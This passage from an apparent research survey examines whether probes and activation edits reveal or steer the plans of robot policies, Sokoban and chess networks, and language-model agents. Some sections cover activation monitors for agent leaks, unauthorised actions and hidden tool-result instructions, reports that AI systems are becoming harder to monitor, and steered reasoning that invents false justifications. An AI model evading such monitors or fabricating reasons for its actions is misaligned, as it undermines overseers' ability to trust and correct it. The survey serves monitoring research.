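Here τ_o is the planned path without the patch, τ_patch is the path with it, and τ_ref is the path the policy plans when the instruction is for the other object. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of τ_ref and 1 if it redirects the movement completely.

The most informative runs were those in which the banana's position in its original scene matched the apple's position in the new scene. In these runs, a patch that carried only the target's location would not change the arm's path.

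In the early layers, patching the object's name still turned the arm towards the banana. In the later layers that supply the action part of the network, the same patch had almost no effect, with E no larger than 0.05 in either direction. When the target's location did differ between the runs, patching those layers gave E values of 0.42 to 0.88. By then, the network had combined the name and the picture into a location to reach for. In π0.5, both text tokens and image tokens carried this location.

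The action part of π0.5 seems to take most of this information from a few layers. Patching three adjacent layers produced more than 70 percent of the full redirection. On a real robot, Swann and colleagues let the action tokens attend to the rest of the network only in layers 14 to 16. The robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the unrestricted policy. Park and colleagues' filter uses a head in layer 12, outside that range, so a robot may be able to reach its targets without that head, even if the head predicts them.

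These patches are good evidence of control, but only over the first planned movement, and they were tested on 13 pairs of objects and two positions. The experiments also didn't test what happens when an object's current location differs from its usual one. In Swann and colleagues' scenes, text tokens carried the current location. In Zhang and colleagues' scenes, action tokens that took information from the text were biased toward the usual place. Training on LIBERO, where each requested object has a fixed place, may have taught the text tokens to carry that place instead of the current location.

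Grant and colleagues patched much closer to the final output and throughout each episode. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then wrote them over those in the last two layers of its action part at every step of a different task. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the resulting movement was more similar to the recorded task than to the current one. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. In SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the movement was more similar to the recorded task only 52 and 57 percent of the time, so the result depends heavily on the network's design.

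Grant and colleagues tested a real arm on two tasks, one with a soft toy and a bowl and the other with blocks to stack. The patched arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then took the object that the arm had picked up in the recorded run and moved it 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the patched arm went to the object's old coordinates, where it picked up the wrong block or nothing.

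Grant and colleagues think this explains why policies fail when objects move. In their view, the network has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. The patched layers do specify coordinates, but overwriting them at every step is close to replaying a recorded movement, and a replay would miss a moved object however the policy normally chooses its target. Without the patch, the same policy went to the moved object. A readout from these layers could reveal where the arm is heading, but by then the network has nearly finished computing the movement, which anyone can read from the action chunk.

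## Can a probe read a game-playing agent's plan before it acts?

Jiang and colleagues' probes on robot policies identified the requested object, even though the arm usually ignored it. Most game-playing agents receive no instruction, so researchers have to train a probe for the next target on what the agent later does. The most detailed work of this kind uses Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded routes from a Sokoban agent's network, then edited them to change where the agent went.

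### The game and the agent

The board has 8 by 8 squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the space behind it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires planning routes several pushes ahead.

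The agent learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels and solves 97.3 percent of new ones. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game to plan with. Its network keeps a memory from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, with the same board as input. Each round of updates is called a tick.

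### Labels from the rest of the episode

Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network might plan square by square, and they probed for two properties of each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left, right or "never", meaning not again in this episode.

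These labels depend on what happens later in the episode, so the researchers let the agent finish before labelling every square at every step. If the agent pushes a box to the right off a certain square at step 30, and no other box ever leaves that square, its label is "right" until that push and "never" afterwards. The labels record what the agent actually does, including its mistakes, so a probe that predicts them is predicting the agent's own behaviour.

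For each square, the probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores there. It computes a weighted sum of them for each of the five answers, using 160 weights in total. Finding a route from a box to a target requires information about walls and boxes all over the board, which the probe does not receive directly. If the probe gives the right answers, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to find the route.

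For box pushes, "never" is correct for about nine squares in ten, so a probe could have high accuracy without identifying any route. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five possible predictions. For each prediction, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where *P* is the share of those predictions that are correct and *R* is the share of true cases that the probe identifies. For box pushes, the average was 0.93 in the second layer. A similar probe given only the raw contents of the square scored 0.25, because it almost always predicted "never". For the agent's own steps, the scores were 0.86 and 0.23.

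One square of the raw board contains very little information, so a probe that reads only that square is an easy baseline to beat. When both probes could read a block of 3 by 3 squares, the raw-board score for box pushes rose to 0.52, while the score from the network's memory rose less, to 0.95. The gap shows that the agent's network has computed something that a simple probe can't get from the board. But access to the network may not be necessary, since a more powerful predictor, or a copy of the agent run forward, might do as well.

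### What changes with more time to think

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded routes matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

A set of specially designed levels shows how the extra time helps the agent. The agent starts near a box, which stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target brings an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without any extra time, but it needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

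In five illustrated levels with the longest corridor, the plan decoded after the usual three ticks included the fatal push. The agent failed all five without extra time. With more ticks, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed to moving the first box out of the way.

On ordinary levels, which the agent nearly always solves, the agent's plan and the correct solution are usually the same. In the corridor levels the two differed, and the probe showed the agent's mistake. But five examples are too few to establish how reliably a probe reveals mistakes in advance.

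The evidence from other unfamiliar levels also consists of examples. When the researchers blocked a planned route with a wall, the decoded plan switched to another. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

### Making the agent take the longer route

The probe's weights for an answer form a list of 32 numbers, the same length as the memory for one square. Bush and colleagues could therefore edit the plan by simple addition:

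g′ = g + w

Here *g* is the memory at a square and *w* holds the probe's weights for the answer they want to insert.

The researchers designed levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it took the short path. In one level, they added the "never" vector to squares along the short path at every step. They also added the vector for "down" to the first square of the long path, so that the network would represent the agent as stepping onto that square with a downward move. They stopped adding the "down" vector once the agent had reached the square. After four steps, the decoded plan ran along the whole long path, although they had edited only its first square, so the network had apparently worked out the rest of the route itself.

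A second set of levels offered a short and a long route for pushing one of the boxes. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The success rates over 200 levels of each kind, in percent, were as follows:

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
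|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the decoded plan helps control what the agent does, and the test covers whole episodes rather than a single movement. The random vectors still worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the memory along the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. In the agent-path levels, then, much of the effect came from marking the short path as closed.

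How well a probe reads a layer is a poor guide to how well edits to that layer will work. For box pushes, the probes scored about 0.87 in both the first and third layers, but edits succeeded 56 percent of the time in the first and 81 percent in the third. In a nine-layer version of the agent, box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8.

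### Which box comes next

The decoded plan maps the routes for all the boxes but doesn't directly show the order in which the agent will move them. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 weights, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of moves.

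In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of the same design and tested it on hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.86 and correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is by far the longest lead time among the signals described so far, but the data excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming.

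Probes for the next target were less successful, scoring 0.74 for the next box and 0.54 for the next target square. Editing the memory with these two probes changed the agent's action as intended in about 5 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for the box-direction probe. The box-direction figure rose to 82.5 percent when Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it could turn the box in any of the three other directions. They did this because the agent tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

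The agent's behaviour also suggests when to trust the readout. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the box-direction probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same point in other episodes, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The circling therefore seems to give the network time to finish its plan, so a plan decoded at that stage is likely to change.

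### How the network stores and extends the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found the routes without training a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 "path channels". Many of these represent movement in a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

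To test these labels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3 percent drop, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

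Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then a short-term channel takes over. The network therefore keeps some information about order, which may help an observer tell which part of the plan comes first. Another group of channels represents only the next action. Editing one type of next-action channel changed the action as intended in 99.7 percent of cases. Like a robot's action chunk, though, these channels give hardly any advance notice.

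Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its plan. Its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network could solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The main analysis covers one trained network, and four others showed the same kinds of channels and weights.

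### Future moves in a chess network

Sokoban agents are small, and their memory is laid out like the board, which makes a plan easy to find. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in a transformer with 109 million weights. The transformer is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines it with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied the network without the search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could examine what it computes for each square.

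Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To test whether the rook's move, the third in the sequence, influences the network's choice of the first, they changed a detail of the position that affects which move is best. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into a run on the original.

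In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That drop would turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. Doing it at the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move lands and the one they had changed, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

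A probe given the square where the first move lands identified where the third would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The network solves all of these puzzles, so the line it follows is also the best line, and the probe could be decoding either.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves too. The probes' accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on an untrained network. Head 12 mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and in two other kinds of puzzle no single head had a strong effect. A readout built on head 12 would therefore work only in some positions.

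Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. The network can evidently represent more than one line at once, so a probe may decode a future move from a line the network won't play.

### Winning moves that the network finds but doesn't play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for puzzles where Leela's network doesn't choose the best line. They fed each layer's activations into the network's output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final layer produced a different one.

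The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes decoded the third move of the winning line with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. Disturbing that move's square still lowered the probability of the winning first move. But an observer who decoded the winning line and expected the network to play it would have been wrong every time.

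The winning line sacrificed material in 87 percent of the puzzles, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play in the late layers overrode the solution. They edited the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. These results support their explanation but don't show how the network implements the preference.

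The network often switched moves very late. In 63 percent of the puzzles, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention step, and only the final processing step replaced it. An earlier readout can therefore decode a plan that affects the network's calculations and still give the wrong next move.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese but doesn't always go there

An agent can also fall back on a place, much as the network in the chess puzzles fell back on a kind of move that usually works. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that had learned to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes found it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

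This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which conditions change and an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" lead to nearly the same place, so the agent's behaviour there doesn't reveal which goal it has learned.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese, with high values at its location. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the point where it had to choose a direction changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, it changed in 11 percent.

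They could also steer the agent by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, at a chosen location in one of these channels. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. So these channels encode the cheese's location and partly control where the agent goes, but that may not be enough to reveal its goal.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and the agent went to the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A readout that took the location marked in the channels as the agent's destination would be right no more often than that, because the channels mark where the cheese is, whether or not the agent goes there. A simple formula based on three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 percent of the time without using any data from inside the network.

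The steering also worked less well for places further from the route to the top-right corner, even when the researchers had removed the cheese from the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. Both the marked location and the habit of going to the corner influence the agent's choice.

A location that the agent represents and can use is therefore not necessarily its goal. In this network, the representation indicates where the cheese is more than where the agent is going. Similarly, π0.5's attention from an object's name could locate a moved object that the arm didn't reach for. The Sokoban probes come closer to showing where the agent is going because their labels record what it later did. Even with such labels, a probe for the maze agent would need training mazes where the cheese and the corner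 are far apart.

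## Do internal signals predict better than watching or simulating the agent?

The Sokoban agent's memory contains a readable plan, but the network computed that plan from boards an observer could also have seen. If a policy is a fixed function of its observations, it isn't obvious why anyone should read its activations instead of looking at them directly.

Information theory makes the puzzle exact. Take a policy with no memory and no randomness, and let *o* be the observation, *h* the activations and *A* the agent's next action. Then

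I(A; h | o) = 0

The left side measures how much learning *h* reduces an observer's uncertainty about *A* if the observer already knows *o*. Since *o* completely determines *h*, the reduction is zero. The same holds if *A* is a later outcome, such as which object the arm will be holding in ten seconds. Chance events may affect that outcome, but *h* contains no information about them that *o* lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives this result for monitors that read the activations of language-model agents.

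### Why activations can still help

The formula assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show why this is a problem using the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages in theory already contain the opponent's plans, because enough computation would decrypt them. Decryption therefore adds no information, but the decrypted text is far more useful in practice.

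Their measure of usable information therefore depends on a set *V* of predictors that the observer is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to it. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in *V* can achieve without *X* as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with *X* as input.

Suppose the arm is equally likely to go for the bowl or the bottle, so the surprise without any input is 1 bit. If no linear predictor can do better than chance from the pixels, the pixels contain no usable information for linear predictors. If a linear predictor on the activations always gives the correct object a probability of 0.9, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits, and the activations contain at least 0.85 bits of usable information. A large network trained on the pixels might do just as well, in which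 case the activations would have no advantage for an observer who could train one. Whether internal signals predict better therefore depends on which predictors the observer can use and how much training data they have.

Activations can also contain information that the current observation lacks. An agent with memory carries over facts from earlier frames, which help an observer who sees only the current frame but not one who has recorded the whole episode. Activations can also reflect random draws. Someone who reads π0.5's network after it has drawn the noise for a movement may learn which of several possible movements is forming. This gives little advance notice, because the next action chunk starts from new noise.

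### Predicting four Sokoban agents

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how much access to an agent's internals helps in predicting its actions, using four types of Sokoban agent. MuZero has a learned world model, a network that predicts what each move would lead to. Before every move, it searches through possible continuations in this model and picks the move it has explored most. Thinker also has a world model, but learns how to plan with it. DRC, the design that Bush and colleagues probed, has no world model but seems to plan within its memory. IMPALA shows no sign of planning and, in the version tested, has no memory.

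The researchers then trained separate networks to predict each agent's behaviour. The baseline predictor received the current board and the agent's current action. Another predictor also received some of the agent's internals:

- for MuZero, the line of play that its search had visited most;
- for Thinker, all the lines it had tried, with a summary of its search;
- for DRC, its memory after each round of updates;
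- for IMPALA, the activations of its last convolutional layer.

The training data ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 steps of play, and the test data contained 10,000 steps. One task was to predict the agent's next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. The other was to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular square within five steps. The researchers chose this square at random from the empty ones and painted it blue, which had no effect on the game.

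With 50,000 training steps, seeing MuZero's plan raised the rate of predicting all five actions correctly from 40 to 87 percent. If the errors were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83 to 97 percent. Thinker's plans helped about as much, and both agents' plans also clearly improved predictions about the blue square. But MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan, so its current plan doesn't fully determine what it will do.

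Hidden activations only moderately improved predictions of DRC's and IMPALA's actions. IMPALA comes close to the policy in the puzzle. It had no memory, and the researchers always used its most probable action, so its activations contained no information beyond what was on the board. They must have helped by putting that information in a form that was easier for the predictor to use. DRC's memory could also have supplied facts from earlier frames. Chung and colleagues leave open whether it helped because it contained a plan or because it was easier to learn from.

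For the blue square, the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all, probably because the square had no effect on reward, so the networks didn't need to represent it. Consistent with this, predictions improved slightly when the predictor also received IMPALA's earlier layers, which are closer to the raw picture. The world models did represent the square, because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole picture. Activations may likewise not help predict whether a robot will knock over a vase if the vase didn't matter in the robot's training.

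### Running a copy of the agent

An observer with a copy of the policy can also run it in a simulation and see what it does. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the resulting sequence to the predictor. When the world model was accurate, these sequences predicted both the actions and the blue square even better than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did.

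The researchers then made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it to a quarter of its usual width, randomly cancelled 25 percent of the agent's actions, or displayed the player up to one step away from its true position. The smaller model sometimes showed a box passing through a wall. The simulated player gradually faded when actions were cancelled, and vanished when its displayed position was wrong.

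In these conditions, action predictions based on explicit plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search like MuZero's depends more on good estimates of rewards and future success than on an accurate picture of the board. But a policy run in a faulty simulation is given boards unlike any in its training, so it may behave differently than in the real game. The results for the blue square were mixed, because a plan made with a poor model can contain the right moves and still get the player's position wrong.

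The researchers never simulated MuZero or Thinker. Each would have to plan again at every simulated step, so the world model would need to predict ten steps ahead instead of five. The plan-based results come from these two agents and the simulation-based results from two others, so some of the difference may be due to the agents. The tests with a degraded model also used only one trained agent of each type.

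An observer can read an agent's plan only if the agent makes one in a form people can interpret, and most of the robot policies described so far don't. Hidden activations are available in any neural network, but the observer needs labelled episodes to learn to read them, and the activations may omit whatever the agent had no reason to represent. Simulating the agent doesn't require interpreting its network, but the world model must produce inputs in the form the policy expects, which for a robot means realistic camera pictures. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that errors can build up over long simulated sequences and that researchers need to check predictions against real outcomes.

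Explicit plans may become more common in robots. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes systems that predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one. One of them is a planner that uses imagined sequences to find likely failures and revise its plan. An observer could read these predictions directly, as with MuZero's search.

### Comparing a probe with a predictor on the same input

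The natural baseline for a probe is a good predictor that receives the agent's observations instead of its activations. This comparison is now fairly common for language-model agents, whose observations are mostly text.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A linear probe used the second agent's activations just before each output to predict whether it would contain the secret. Raghav compared outputs only within the same scenario and round, so a predictor couldn't score well just by learning that leaks tend to come early. On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUC was 0.98. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.96, and a language model that read the transcript without training on labelled examples scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage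 over the language model therefore came from training on labels.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, which determines whether an action is authorised. Right after the agent read that fact, a readout of its activations predicted a later unauthorised action with an AUC of 0.580, and a trained text classifier scored 0.546. When the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act, the readout scored 0.941 and the classifier 0.934. A language model that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.944 on a subset of the cases.

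At this last moment, which method did better depended on the harmless actions used for comparison. The activations separated unauthorised actions from the agent's other actions better than the text classifier did (0.985 against 0.916). When the harmless cases were the same action with permission, the text classifier did better (0.945 against 0.916), probably because the permission appeared in the text.

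In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose a fairer way to measure what activations add to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline input alone and another on that input plus the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. Activations that contained only what the baseline missed could score poorly on their own but still be valuable when combined with it.

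Gao made this kind of comparison in four settings. The evidence supported a gain from adding activations in two of them, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse. For refusals, the AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.935. The evidence didn't support a gain in the other two settings, which involved agents using tools. When predicting whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's result, the AUC was 0.786 without activations and 0.799 with them. The agent carried out the instruction in only 38 test cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

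An observer with a copy of the model can also recompute activations from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested how closely this rerun has to match the original in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). Their monitors predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Replaying the exact text worked about as well as using the original activations, as the formula implies. When the rerun used a different format, an added instruction or a paraphrased question, monitors trained on the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUC. The advantage was often larger when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour.

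In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe of a language model's internal signals to look for traces of routes the model could have taken but didn't. The probe scored 0.020 on pairs of cases, well below the 0.195 scored by a baseline predictor that received the text and the model's choice. A later test showed that a probe can sometimes use another shortcut, identifying the chosen option and then finding the unchosen one by elimination.

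### Recent movements and arbitrary labels

A robot arm that has been moving left for half a second is probably going to something on the left. The activations of the model controlling it likely reflect this, since *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that linear probes recover a robot's current position (R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they recover its actions. A probe for the next target may therefore mainly track the arm, as Kim and colleagues' drawer readouts apparently did. Comparing the probe with a baseline trained on the last second or so of movement would show how much the probe adds.

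*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Language-model agents watched a partner and predicted what it would do next. Their accuracy in naming the type of action fell by 16 points on average when naming the action already under way no longer counted as correct. Chung and colleagues' baseline predictor saw only the current board and action, so adding the player's last few moves might have given it some of the benefit of DRC's memory.

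Probes can also memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it could learn almost any assignment of labels to words.

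For a robot, the equivalent test would assign each training scene an arbitrary target and check whether the probe can learn it. If it can, its predictions may come from memorising what usually happens in each scene. This is a serious risk in LIBERO-Object, which has only ten scenes. In Sokoban, testing on new levels largely prevents this, because an answer memorised for one level is of little use on another.

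The arbitrary labels have to be chosen to test for the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from successive points in a model's reasoning, where earlier states succeed more often at the task being probed. One control therefore gives every position in the sequence its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The second control would suit a robot that always picks something up early in an episode and puts it down late, because a probe could predict its next subgoal just from how much of the episode has passed.

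## Do language-model agents carry their next step in their activations?

A language-model agent acts by producing text or commands that another program carries out. Its next target can be a tool to call (such as a calculator), a screen element to click, or a subgoal (such as fetching a key before going to a locked door). The model produces its output one token at a time, so researchers can measure how many tokens in advance an internal signal predicts the target.

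Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can often find the next step there without a probe. This method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to figures from the institute's work, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly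 every year.

An observer can read an agent's next step from its activations even if the agent hasn't written anything down, but only if the step is present early enough and in a form that a readout can extract.

### Text settled in advance

A model that produces one token at a time could still work out later tokens in advance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's model Claude planned rhyme words before completing a line of poetry. A rhyme word is a kind of target, because the rest of the line has to lead up to it.

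*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that language models usually don't plan far ahead. Probes predicted later tokens from a model's hidden states during its written reasoning. For the next two steps, the correct token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time. Predictions further ahead worked only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. If an agent has only a handful of tools to choose from, five guesses could cover most of them.

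Probes can also predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written any of it, but *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that long reasoning makes this harder for a linear probe. In one test with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network had an AUC of 0.76. The neural network picked up some of the signal that the linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, missed.

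### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether a model's decision to call a tool can be detected before it writes any reasoning. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether each model called a tool. They then used a linear probe to predict the outcome from the activations just before the first token of reasoning. Across the two models and two benchmarks, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 in all four cases and above 0.95 in three.

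The probes give a long lead compared with the other signals. In the examples used in a later experiment, the reasoning averaged between 158 and 1,062 tokens, depending on the group. The probes' accuracy dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end in more than 80 percent of cases. In the rest, either the early prediction was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome, and an early alarm would have been mistaken either way.

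The main results don't include a baseline that reads only the request and the list of tools. That comparison matters because, in tests by Raghav and by Fayyazi and colleagues, trained text classifiers did nearly as well as the probes just before the action. In one of the benchmarks, the cases where the model shouldn't call a tool are requests that none of the tools fit, and a good text classifier might often recognise these.

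To test whether the signal influences the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average activations in no-call cases from the average in call cases. They then added or subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector while the model ran, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's memory. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision in 11 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed it. Because the researchers applied the vector throughout the prompt and the response, the experiment shows that this direction in the activations influences the decision, but not that the activations before the reasoning determine it.

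The written reasoning often adapted to the edit. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. On the same benchmark, two other language models compared Qwen3-4B's responses with and without the edit. Among the cases where the edit had produced a tool call, they agreed on the main change in 58. In 53 of those, the change was invented support, such as made-up facts or user intentions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have been misled about why the model called the tool.

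Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of control in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, though with almost no lead time. They turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so its first output token either opened a tool call or began an ordinary reply. They then wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb changed the model's decision.

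The vector is the average difference in activations between paired prompts, taken at the last prompt token in layer 24. Adding it once, at that token, produced a tool call in every "discuss"-type test case, and subtracting it prevented the call in every "write"-type case. The vector would have little value as a readout here, because anyone who knew how the pairs were built could predict the decision from the verb.

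### Needing a tool and calling it

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool, which is a separate question from whether it will call one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it, and their probes predicted this with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. But the models often called tools they didn't need. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

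Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often models' use of a tool doesn't match their need for it. Four models attempted each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator, and the researchers counted a model as needing one for any problem it failed at least once. When they then made a calculator available, the models' use of it didn't match their need in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of cases.

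Llama-3.2-3B had the largest mismatch. A perfect readout of its need for the calculator would have predicted its calls correctly 46 percent of the time. Assuming it would never use the calculator would have been right about 72 percent of the time.

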